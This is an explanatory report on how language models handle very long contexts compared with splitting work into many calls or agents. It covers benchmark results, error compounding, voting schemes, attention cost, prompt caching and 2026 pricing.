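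Magic used a more demanding test for its 100-million-token model. The model is given a long list of pairs of random strings, in which the first string leads to a second, the second to a third, and so on. In the easier version, it can follow the chain one link at a time and write down each string, as in a chain of thought. In the harder version, it has to jump straight from the first string to, for example, the sixth. Magic found that the model did worse when it had to jump three or more links without writing anything down. So even in a toy task built for very long contexts, having all the text available didn't make it easy for the model to connect the strings.

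### Following connections through a text

GraphWalks tests the same ability in ordinary language models. The context contains a list of links between nodes, which are named by random strings. Suppose A links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to E and F. In the harder task, breadth-first search, the model might have to list the nodes exactly two steps from A, which are D, E and F. The easier task is to list a node's parents, the nodes that link directly to it. To find the parents of F, the model only has to look for links that end in F.

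Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these scores in its report on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos 5, a model released in June. Each score combines the share of the correct nodes that the model listed with the share of its listed nodes that were correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| Task and length in tokens | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256,000 | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
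| Parents, 1 million | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Breadth-first, 256,000 | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Breadth-first, 1 million | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

Mythos 5 lost only 2.5 points on the parents task when the text became four times longer, but nearly 12 on breadth-first search. In a search like this, one early miss causes many later ones. If each node links to three new ones, there are 27 nodes three steps from the start, and a model that overlooks one of the first three nodes also misses the nine that descend from it. It would score 80 even if it made no other mistakes, so a result like 79.4 may reflect a few early misses more than a general inability to read the text.

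Chroma reasonably objects to using GraphWalks to measure context rot, because a longer input contains a bigger graph, which makes the search itself harder. We therefore can't attribute the whole drop from 91.1 to 79.4 to length, although anyone doing a real task in a long context will face both the added length and the extra work.

GPT-5.5 probably looks somewhat worse in the table than it should, because Anthropic took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI and tested the Claude models under slightly different rules. Anthropic told Claude to list nodes at exactly the given distance, while the original instructions could also mean all nodes up to that distance. It also gave full marks for an empty answer when no nodes qualified, while the published scoring gives zero. Outsiders can't check the million-token results through Anthropic's public service because those problems are slightly too long for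 it.

Even allowing somewhat for the scoring, the companies seem to rank differently on the two tests. GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.7 on MRCR, but Opus 4.7's successor, Opus 4.8, was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on all four versions of GraphWalks. A single figure for a model's usable context would therefore be misleading, because a model can be better at telling similar passages apart than at following links, or the reverse.

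For multi-step reasoning, the gap had narrowed by June 2026 but not closed. On GraphWalks at a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored five points higher than Mythos Preview and 11 higher than Opus 4.8. A model that could run code on the text could easily avoid the problem, because a short program can search a graph of this size perfectly. That only works when the connections are as explicit as they are in GraphWalks. A program can't easily detect, for example, that a remark in one email explains a decision in another.

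Anthropic's test settings also suggest that a full window isn't always the best choice. For BrowseComp, in which a model searches the web for obscure facts, Anthropic let Mythos 5 use ten million tokens in total but summarised the context whenever it reached 200,000, a fifth of the window. The system card doesn't give a reason, which may have been cost or speed. For DRACO, a set of research questions, the company used up to 980,000 tokens without summarising the context, because doing so didn't significantly help.

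Anthropic changed how it measures long contexts twice between February and September 2026. In February it reported both MRCR and GraphWalks for Opus 4.6. The long-context section of the June card has only GraphWalks. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, that section has only ProgramBench, a test in which a model rebuilds a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. ProgramBench is closer to what people use long contexts for, but the model fills much of the context with its own work. A low score could come from poor programming as easily as from poor reading. There is also no longer a comparable series of scores for Claude.

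### Counting and combining

A model that retrieves facts well from a long context may still count poorly. It can find one fact while using almost none of the rest of the text, but a count depends on every entry. A model that judges 1,000 customer messages with 99 percent accuracy will get about ten wrong. Some of those errors will cancel out, but the total will seldom be exactly right.

The best direct evidence comes from OOLONG, a labelling test. In Sandlund's study, GPT-5.4's score on it fell by a third as documents grew from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens.

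However, GPT-5.4 is a weak guide to the best current models. It scored 39 on MRCR in Subquadratic's comparison, and GPT-6 Astra, the model that has come closest to solving retrieval, has since reached 96.3 near a million tokens. Astra may well be much better at counting too, but OpenAI's launch table lists only MRCR results under long context, so it doesn't show whether this is true.

Mai and Attia describe RULER as 13 tasks in four groups: retrieval, tracing connections, aggregation and answering questions. Subquadratic reports that Savant averages 92.6 percent over all 13 at four million tokens. That is a strong result at that length, but an average can hide a failure in one group. A model that scored 100 on 11 tasks and 52 on the other two would also average 92.6.

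Savant did less well on LongBench V2, scoring 68 percent. The questions in that test require more understanding, and the texts run from 8,000 to two million tokens. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over several documents, Savant scored 84.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 82.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 84.2. Savant is a long-context specialist with a four-million-token window, and the other two are general models. Their similar scores suggest that a longer window gives little advantage on documents that already fit in an ordinary one.

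Summarising also uses the whole text. AI Central cites HELMET, a Princeton benchmark on which most models got worse at summarisation beyond 32,000 tokens. That result also comes from older models, and Mai and Attia's leaderboard, which tests summarisation as well as MRCR, dates from September 2025.

There is no good evidence that the gap has closed for aggregation, but the evidence that it remains open comes mostly from models that OpenAI and others have since replaced. A company that wants an accurate count from a million tokens of messages would take an unnecessary risk by putting them all in one context, since counting is easy to split across calls.

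## How errors grow in long runs and in divided work

A model can fail at a long task even when every step is easy, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and the model gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time. The chance that every step goes right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. At 99.99 percent per step the chance rises to 90 percent, and at 99 percent it falls to about one in 23,000.

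Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, reverse the calculation to ask how many steps a model can do before its chance of success falls to a given level. If *p* is the accuracy per step and *s* is the chance of success, the number of steps is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Accuracy per step | All of 100 steps right | All of 1,000 steps right | Steps at which success is 50% likely |
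|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than a point to its score on short questions, but lets it do tasks ten times as long. So progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly. This strengthens the case for long single runs, because a better model may get through thousands of steps without a scaffold.

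The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same and that the model never corrects a mistake. In real work, mistakes can often be corrected. If a coding agent with 99 percent accuracy runs tests and fixes nine out of ten of its errors before they do harm, its effective accuracy is 99.9 percent.

### Voting on each step

Splitting the task into 1,000 calls doesn't reduce the number of steps that can go wrong. But it lets the scaffold check each answer before the next call builds on it, and the simplest check is to make every call three times and take the majority answer. With 99 percent accuracy, at least two of three independent tries go wrong with probability

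3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

and the chance that all 1,000 steps succeed rises from almost nothing to about 74 percent. Running the whole task three times and voting on the final results would achieve very little, because almost every run would contain a mistake somewhere.

The calculation depends on the tries failing independently, and three calls to the same model with the same prompt often don't. The company checking which of its 3,000 contracts let the supplier raise prices might have one that ties the price to inflation without mentioning an increase. If the model doesn't recognise this as a price rise, it will probably miss it on all three calls.

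Whether voting helps therefore depends on how errors are spread across steps, as well as on average accuracy. If a model has a 1 percent chance of error on each of 1,000 steps, voting works as described. If it always gets the same ten steps wrong and the other 990 right, its average accuracy is still 99 percent, but voting doesn't help. Voting makes errors more likely on steps that the model usually, but not always, gets wrong. For example, if one try fails 60 percent of the time, a majority of three fails about 65 percent of the time.

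### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested the limits of splitting and voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models that wrote out all the moves in one run usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

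Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returns the next move and the new position. It receives nothing else from the million-move history.

MAKER keeps asking for answers to the same step until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

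*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

At 99 percent accuracy, a lead of three votes leaves an error rate of about one in a million per step, so a million steps would all succeed only 34 percent of the time. With a lead of four, they would all succeed 99 percent of the time, and each step would need about four calls on average. A lead of five would be enough for 100 million steps. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of calls per step grows slowly as the task gets longer.

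The same analysis gives a reason to keep calls short. If each call makes *m* moves and a vote counts only when the whole sequence matches, the expected cost of *s* steps is roughly

*c* *s* *k* / (*p*ᵐ⁻¹ (2*p* − 1))

where *c* is the cost of generating one step. Long answers seldom match, because each one is likely to contain a different mistake. At 99 percent accuracy, the *p*ᵐ⁻¹ term alone makes calls of 1,000 moves about 23,000 times as expensive as calls of one move. But at 99.99 percent it adds only about 10 percent. The argument for very small calls therefore gets much weaker as models improve, even if the task still needs some splitting.

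For the full experiment, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a cheap model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. MAKER discarded any answer in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. About 10 percent of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1 percent of shorter ones. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

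Even in such a uniform task, some errors had a shared cause. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two steps. When the researchers allowed long answers and had software repair bad formatting, both votes were wrong on many more steps. Discarding the long or badly formatted answers reduced that number.

Step 10,241 was the worst. The prompt listed the disks on one peg from bottom to top, beginning with 14 and ending with 2. Disk 2 was therefore on top, but the model often took disk 14 for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. It wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the wrong votes between two candidates. The right answer won after 18 votes. If the model had read that list backwards slightly more often, the whole run could have failed.

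A small pilot might miss such a step. Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 random steps twice beforehand, and none went wrong both times. With an error rate near one in 1,000, that result was likely whether or not the million steps included a few bad ones.

### What the puzzle left out

The experiment shows that a weak model can carry out an enormous number of steps reliably, but the researchers had already done the difficult part of the decomposition. The prompt included the strategy, which is to move the smallest disk every other turn, always in the same direction, and to make the only other legal move in between. The researchers also decided in advance what would count as a step. The state of the puzzle fits in a short list, so no call needs a record of the earlier moves. MAKER can also check whether two answers agree by comparing them exactly, whereas two summaries of a legal argument would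 be much harder to compare.

A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to test how reliably models follow instructions, so they gave the models no tools. That is reasonable, but a single agent that can write code wouldn't need a million calls to solve the puzzle.

They distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which includes finding the strategy. In a preliminary experiment, they had GPT-4.1-mini propose ways to split multiplication problems and vote on them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step towards automating the split, but any such model has probably seen a familiar way to divide up multiplication many times.

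### Mistakes that stay in the context

The opening calculation assumed that a model is as accurate on its thousandth step as on its first. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of several common words. On every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The models in this test had to answer without reasoning first. Nearly all of them did the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no errors.

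Their accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on. Either context rot or the mistakes already in the conversation could explain this. To separate the two, the researchers edited the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

With a completely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect. But all the models, including these, did worse on the next total when the history contained more wrong ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

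Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to think before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Asking models without this training to write out their steps or check their previous answers didn't reliably remove the effect.

This result is important for long single runs, but it doesn't quite show that a reasoning model can ignore mistakes in its context. The experiment removed the model's earlier reasoning from the history and kept only its answers, so the model partly started fresh on each turn. Sinha and colleagues think this may be one reason for the improvement, along with reinforcement learning, which rewards success more than plausible continuation. They got a similar benefit without reasoning by showing Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns. That works on this task because the latest total contains everything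 the model needs from earlier turns, as the disk positions do in MAKER.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. The table shows how many words each model could add up in a single answer while getting the total right at least 80 percent of the time. The last column shows what the compounding formula implies if every error makes the total wrong.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate per step |
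|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These models are from 2025, and the latest ones can probably complete longer runs. GPT-5 was already accurate enough for many tasks of a few hundred steps, but at its implied error rate, a million steps would contain about 100 errors.

Voting helped much less in this task than in the Towers of Hanoi. Sinha and colleagues sampled Gemma3-12B several times per turn, using about as many tokens as one written chain of thought, and the majority answer was only slightly better than a single answer. Letting the model reason helped far more. Voting probably helped little because every sample had to do the same sum without working it out, so the samples tended to fail on the same turns.

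Some evidence suggests that self-conditioning happens in more realistic work. The researchers read through records of failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33 percent on WebShop (a simulated shop), and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks). In one WebShop failure, the agent got stuck rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These are subjective judgments about failures only, so they don't show how often a fresh context would have prevented the failure.

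### Where a split text loses information

In the Towers of Hanoi, each call gets everything it needs. A long document is different, because no one knows in advance which parts depend on each other. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the errors that this causes from those of the models themselves. In their system, worker calls each read one chunk of a text and write notes, and a manager call combines the notes into an answer. They write the share of a perfect score that the system keeps as a product:

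*ρ* = *ρ*(task) × *ρ*(aggregation) × *ρ*(model)

The task term is the best score any manager could get from ideal notes, divided by a perfect score. It is low when chunks depend on each other, such as when a clause in one chunk uses a term that a distant chunk defines. The aggregation term is the actual manager's score from ideal notes, divided by the best possible score from those notes. It is low when the manager combines good notes badly. The model term is the manager's score from the workers' real notes, divided by its score from ideal notes, so it measures the harm from the workers' mistakes. The product of the three terms is the system's share of a perfect score, so terms of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 give about 68 percent.

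This equation is a way of sorting errors, and it always holds because the intermediate scores cancel out when the ratios are multiplied. Nobody can observe ideal notes directly, so Xu and colleagues infer which term matters most from how scores change with chunk size.

To compare splitting with a single call, they define loss as −log *ρ*, which turns the product into a sum. Splitting has a lower loss on sufficiently long texts if the single model's loss grows faster than linearly with the length of the text, and if the loss added by each extra chunk, including the loss from combining it with the rest, stays below a fixed limit. The second condition means that the total loss from splitting grows at most linearly, so the single model's loss eventually exceeds it.

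Suppose the single call's loss is 0.01*t*² and the split system's is 0.1*t*, where *t* is the length in tens of thousands of tokens. At 50,000 tokens, the single call keeps 78 percent of a perfect score and the split system keeps 61 percent. At 100,000 tokens, both keep 37 percent. At 200,000 tokens, the split system keeps 14 percent and the single call keeps 2 percent.

As the example shows, splitting can beat a single call and still give a terrible answer, because the condition concerns only which method loses less. The condition is also an assumption about how models behave, and on some tests it can't hold as length keeps growing. Guessing on questions with four options scores 25 percent on average, so a single call's loss stops growing once its accuracy falls to that level. For a practical decision, the useful number is the length at which splitting starts to beat a single call, and that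 changes with every new model.

### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues tested the framework on texts of 128,000 tokens, using models from 2024. The table compares one call on the whole text with the best result from splitting it into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Scores are out of 100, and the measure differs between tasks.

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B, whole | Llama 3.1 70B, split | GPT-4o-mini, whole | GPT-4o-mini, split |
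|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | 15 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Find the *k*th largest or smallest number | 9 | 57 | 11 | 55 |
| Open questions | 56 | 63 | 23 | 42 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 23 | 46 | 31 | 48 |
| Summarise a book | 19 | 28 | 13 | 15 |
| Identify a speaker in a script | 18 | 17 | 19 | 18 |

Splitting helped both models on five of the six tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. The larger GPT-4o got 33 percent of the number questions right when it read the whole list, and both of these weaker models beat that by reading the list in parts. The table shows the best result from up to seven chunk sizes, chosen on the same test, so it makes splitting look somewhat better than it would in normal use. Trying each size on about five documents was often enough to find the best or nearly the best one, so a developer could get close to the results in the table.

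Splitting fails on the speaker task, in which the model has to work out a character's hidden name from how the other characters in a script talk to and about that person. The clues are spread over many scenes, and a worker given only one scene lacks the context to identify which details matter. Llama did better with larger chunks, scoring 4 with chunks of 1,000 tokens and 17 with chunks of 64,000. Xu and colleagues also tried overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens on several tasks. The overlap made no difference to Llama's score on the speaker task and gave mixed results elsewhere, presumably because it helps only with connections near a boundary.

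In the number task, the result depends heavily on the instructions the workers get. Suppose one worker sees 3, 9 and 12, another sees 5, 6 and 20, and the question asks for the second-smallest number overall, which is 5. If each worker answers the question for its own list, the manager gets 9 and 6 and can't recover the answer. If each returns its two smallest numbers, the manager gets 3, 9, 5 and 6 and can find the answer. Xu and colleagues had a separate planner model rewrite the instructions in this way, which worked clearly better than passing on the original question.

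They call looking up a value a trivial task, where the method hardly matters. That was true for GPT-4o, which scored 100 on the whole text, but not for Llama, which scored 15. Whether to split therefore depends on the model as well as the task. The best models of late 2026 find passages in a million tokens about as reliably as GPT-4o did in 128,000, so they probably no longer show the large gains in the first row. The speaker task will still be hard to split, because its difficulty comes from the text.

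### When the model has to find the split

Zhang and colleagues also tested their recursive language model (RLM) on tasks that have manageable prompts but require long reasoning. They used LongCoT-mini, a version of a 2026 benchmark by Motwani and colleagues in which each problem consists of subproblems that depend on one another. The last row shows results with hints on how to break such problems down. Scores are percentages.

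| Method | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The overall score rose from 38.7 to 50.6 despite very large losses in maths and computer science. Without hints, the RLM solved about a fifth as many maths problems as GPT-5.2 did alone and about a quarter as many computer science problems. With hints, it did better than GPT-5.2 alone in every subject. The hints raised its computer science score by 35 points with the same model and scaffold, so the earlier failure probably came from how the model used the scaffold, not from such problems being inherently hard to split.

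The large gains in chess and logic are weaker evidence for recursion, because an RLM can also run Python, and a program can search through chess moves or combinations of conditions far more reliably than a model can in words. In this comparison, GPT-5.2 alone had neither Python nor the hints, some of which might have helped it organise its chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues also don't report a LongCoT-mini score for the depth-0 RLM, which can run code but can't call other models.

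GPT-5.2 was the best model in the benchmark's original paper, but OpenAI has since released much stronger ones, such as GPT-6 Astra. A stronger model might solve more of these problems in one chain, which would make the scaffold matter less, or it might choose good splits without hints, which would make the scaffold matter more.

### One agent or several on the same budget

A group of agents often does better than one agent because it uses more computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by giving every arrangement of agents the same tools, prompts and computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks required many actions, such as browsing the web or fixing software. There were four types of group: agents that worked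 separately, agents that reported to a coordinator, agents that talked to one another as equals, and agents that reported to a coordinator but also talked directly to one another.

The results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, which divides well, a group with a coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. On web browsing, agents that talked as equals gained 9.2 percent. On PlanCraft, which requires planning a sequence of actions in a crafting game, every type of group scored 39 to 70 percent lower than the single agent. These are relative changes, so a single agent's score of 40 would become 72 with the largest gain and 12 with the largest loss.

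Part of the explanation is that the agents share a fixed token budget. If a task allows 100,000 tokens, four agents get 25,000 each on average, and they have to use some of those to tell one another what they have done. This communication helps little when each action in a plan depends on the one before. Kim and colleagues found a similar penalty on tasks that involve many tools, because each agent has fewer tokens left to use them properly.

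By the study's measure, groups of separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, because mistakes reached the final answer unchecked. When a coordinator checked results first, the figure fell to 4.4. MAKER's calls are also separate, but they all attempt the same small step and must agree before the next step starts. Agents working on different parts of a job don't have that check.

Extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent scored above about 45 percent. If this holds for newer models, fewer tasks should benefit from a group of agents as models improve. But the 45 percent threshold is only a rough tendency. The statistical model behind it explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance on data it hadn't seen, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of new combinations. Some of the pattern is also arithmetic, because an agent that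 scores 80 percent can't improve by more than a quarter.

Gandhi and colleagues found that recursive agents did far better than a single agent on hard tasks in a crafting game, which seems to conflict with the planning result. But those agents had learned when to delegate and took many more steps, whereas Kim and colleagues tested fixed arrangements on a fixed budget. Under those narrower conditions, their result agrees with that of Tran and Kiela, whose single agent did better on questions where each fact leads to the next.

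Adding agents doesn't necessarily make efficient use of a larger budget either. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, a 2026 study of software development by groups of agents, found that each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. Total use kept rising as the group grew, and beyond about eight agents, use per agent rose too, as coordination took up more of the work.

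## What long contexts and divided calls cost

Coordination takes tokens, but so does a long context, because an agent reprocesses its whole history every turn. Which costs more depends on how much computation attention takes and how companies charge for it.

### What attention compares and stores

A transformer turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, it compares the token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives each of them a score. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. For token *i*, the weight on token *j* is

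*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens up to *i*. In "the tenant lost the letter before reading it", most of the weight for "it" might go to "letter". The model has no way of knowing this in advance, so it compares "it" with everything.

The first token takes one comparison, the second takes two, and so on, so *n* tokens take *n*(*n* + 1)/2, or about *n*²/2. A million tokens take about 500 billion comparisons, and the model repeats them in every layer. If the same text goes into *k* separate calls, each call makes about (*n*/*k*)²/2 comparisons, and together they make

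*k* × (*n*/*k*)²/2 = *n*²/(2*k*)

Twenty chunks of 50,000 tokens need 25 billion comparisons between tokens, a twentieth as many as a single call of a million tokens. The number falls only because tokens in different chunks are not compared.

The rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to the text, and splitting doesn't reduce it. A model with 70 billion parameters might have 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer, each working with lists of 128 numbers. By a rough count of operations, attention over a million tokens would take this model about nine times as much work as everything else. Cutting attention to a twentieth would then cut the total to about a seventh.

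Long contexts also take up memory, because the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new one. Suppose the 64 heads share eight keys and eight values per token in each layer, and each number takes two bytes. One token then takes up 2 × 8 × 128 × 80 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, so a million tokens take up about 328 gigabytes and a chunk of 50,000 tokens takes up about 16 gigabytes. This memory grows linearly with the text, but the provider has to keep it available while the model is writing, and the model has to read all of it for each token it writes.

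### Reading a text once

A customer who pays by the token may see none of this saving. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens at any length. A million input tokens therefore cost $8 whether they are sent in one call or split across twenty, even though Anthropic does less work for the twenty calls.

Other models do charge more for long prompts. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price for the entire request once the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. Anthropic charges five times as much for Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. SubQ Savant, Subquadratic's four-million-token model, has one price for all prompt lengths. The table compares the cost of reading 900,000 tokens in one call and in 18 calls of 50,000, excluding instructions and output.

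| Model | One call | 18 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7.20 | $7.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $18.00 | $9.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.45 | $0.09 |
| SubQ Savant | $0.09 | $0.09 |

Even Haiku's fivefold saving is smaller than the 18-fold reduction in comparisons. Anthropic may have kept a surcharge only on Haiku because attention usually makes up a larger share of the work in a small model.

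It isn't clear whether OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a long-context surcharge. The current price list, *Flagship models*, gives a single input price of $8 for it, while an earlier version of the list had separate columns for short and long contexts. But the current list also gives a single price for GPT-6 Astra, and that model's own page still lists the surcharge.

Splitting can save much more if the chunks go to a cheaper model. A million tokens cost $8 in one call to Fable 5.2 and $0.10 in twenty calls to Haiku 5.5, which is 80 times less. Most of this saving comes from using a weaker model, so it only helps if that model can do the subtask. Anthropic also gives a 50 percent discount on requests that can wait, which suits independent chunks better than an agent run where each turn depends on the last.

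### How prompt caching works

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the service that runs Claude keeps no memory of earlier turns, so an agent's scaffold has to send the instructions, the tool descriptions and everything that has happened so far on every turn. Without a cache, the model would process all of this from the beginning each time.

A prompt cache stores the keys and values of text the model has already processed. When a new request begins with exactly the same text, the model loads them and processes only what comes after. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, this can cut the wait for the first token of a reply by up to 80 percent. The model still does some work on the old text, because each new token has to attend to the stored keys.

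A prompt has to match the cached text from the first token, because the numbers stored for each token depend on everything before it. A scaffold that puts the current time at the top of its instructions therefore makes the rest of the cache useless. Adding or removing a tool or switching to another model has the same effect. Compaction replaces old text with a summary, so the model has to process everything from that point on without the cache.

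For its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to cache text for at least 30 minutes and, for most of them, a tenth of the normal price to read it back. At those rates, an opening shared by ten requests costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the normal price of processing it once, instead of ten times.

### An agent run of 200 turns

Suppose an agent works for 200 turns, and each turn adds 4,000 tokens of tool results and reasoning. The first request contains 4,000 tokens, the second 8,000 and the last 800,000. In total the model receives

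4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 80.4 million tokens

although the agent has produced only 800,000 tokens of new material. If the work is divided into ten runs of 20 turns, each run receives 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 840,000 tokens, and all ten receive 8.4 million. If each run after the first starts from a hand-off note of 5,000 tokens, the notes add 9 × 20 × 5,000 = 900,000.

Cached input for GPT-6 Astra costs $1 per million tokens below the surcharge threshold. At that price, the single context costs about $80, while the ten runs cost $8.40 plus $0.90 for the notes. Even with a flat price per token, the bill grows with roughly the square of the number of turns.

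A real bill also includes a charge for processing each new token once at the higher cache-writing price, and a charge for writing the notes. GPT-6 Astra's surcharge applies to the single context from turn 69 onwards. The next table includes these charges but leaves out the model's other output, and it assumes no surcharge on GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Cached input, per million tokens | One context | Ten runs |
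|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.00, or $2.00 above 272,000 | $167 | $21 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.40 | $40 | $14 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.20 | $24 | $12 |

Splitting cuts the cost of the run to about an eighth on GPT-6 Astra but only to half on Fable 5.2. Most of the $12 cost of the ten runs on Fable is for new tokens, which the model has to process whether or not the work is split.

The total number of tokens sent depends on the number of turns as well as the final length. If the agent took 800 turns of 1,000 tokens to reach the same 800,000, it would send 320 million tokens instead of 80 million. Anthropic recommends letting the model write code that makes several tool calls and returns only the useful part of the results. This cuts the number of turns and keeps the context shorter without splitting the job.

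Long contexts also make pauses expensive. Anthropic's cheaper kind of cache lasts five minutes. If the agent waits longer than that for a person's reply near the end of the run, Fable 5.2 has to process nearly 800,000 tokens again, which costs about $8. In one of the short runs, the same pause would cost at most $0.85. Anthropic will store the text for an hour at twice the normal input price. In October, OpenAI added a 12-hour option at two and a half times the normal price (*Changelog*, 2026).

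### Falling prices for long contexts

Until March 2026, Anthropic charged up to twice as much for requests above 200,000 tokens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic drops the surcharge for million-token context windows*. Cached tokens counted towards the limit, and the higher price applied to every token in a request that crossed it. Anthropic then dropped the surcharge for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Willison (2026) was surprised, because OpenAI and Google still charged more for long prompts.

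Cached tokens have since become much cheaper. Anthropic charges $1.50 per million cached tokens for Opus 4 and $0.20 for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a 60 percent price cut for cached input, to $0.40, but only 20 percent for ordinary input and output. Cuts like these help long agent runs most, because nearly all of their input is cached.

Some prices are rising. Willison reports that Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December 2026, taking cached input from $0.10 to $0.20 per million tokens. Prices also depend on competition and on how badly a company wants customers, so a flat per-token price doesn't prove that long contexts cost no more per token to serve.

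### What sparse attention skips

Sparse attention reduces the amount of computation. For each token, the model selects only a limited number of earlier tokens to attend to. If every token in a million-token text attends to 2,000 others, the model makes about two billion comparisons instead of 500 billion.

The model first has to select which tokens to attend to. It could give every earlier token a quick score and then run full attention on the highest scorers. But it would still have to make about *n*²/2 quick comparisons, so the work would keep growing with the square of the length. Subquadratic, a competitor, makes this criticism of the sparse attention used by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Even so, a quadratic method can still save a lot of work. If a quick comparison takes a hundredth of the work of a full one and the model selects 2,000 tokens each time, it saves about 98.6 percent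 of its attention work on a million tokens and about 91 percent on 50,000.

Subquadratic reports that the computation for both selection and attention in its method grows linearly with input length. It says one attention layer needs 114 times less computation than full attention at one million tokens and 575 times less at four million. Savant's median time to first token was 10.28 seconds with one million tokens of input and 45.00 seconds with four million. That is 4.4 times as long for four times the text, which is close to linear; quadratic attention would take up to 16 times as long. AI Central reports a wait of more than two minutes for a full window on the million-token models of early 2026. The Savant times are the company's own and depend on its hardware as well as its method.

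Splitting a text is a crude form of sparse attention. Dividing it into twenty chunks keeps every comparison within a chunk and drops every comparison between chunks, whatever the text contains. Sparse attention over the whole text can keep a link between the first page and the last if the selection step in a layer rates it as important. If it doesn't, that layer drops the link, as splitting would, though another layer may still pick it up.

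If the computation for attention really grows linearly with text length, splitting a text no longer reduces it. Twenty chunks of 50,000 tokens take as much computation as one text of a million tokens, plus whatever the repeated instructions add. At Savant's price of $0.01 per million cached tokens, all the rereading in the 200-turn run would cost only about $0.80.

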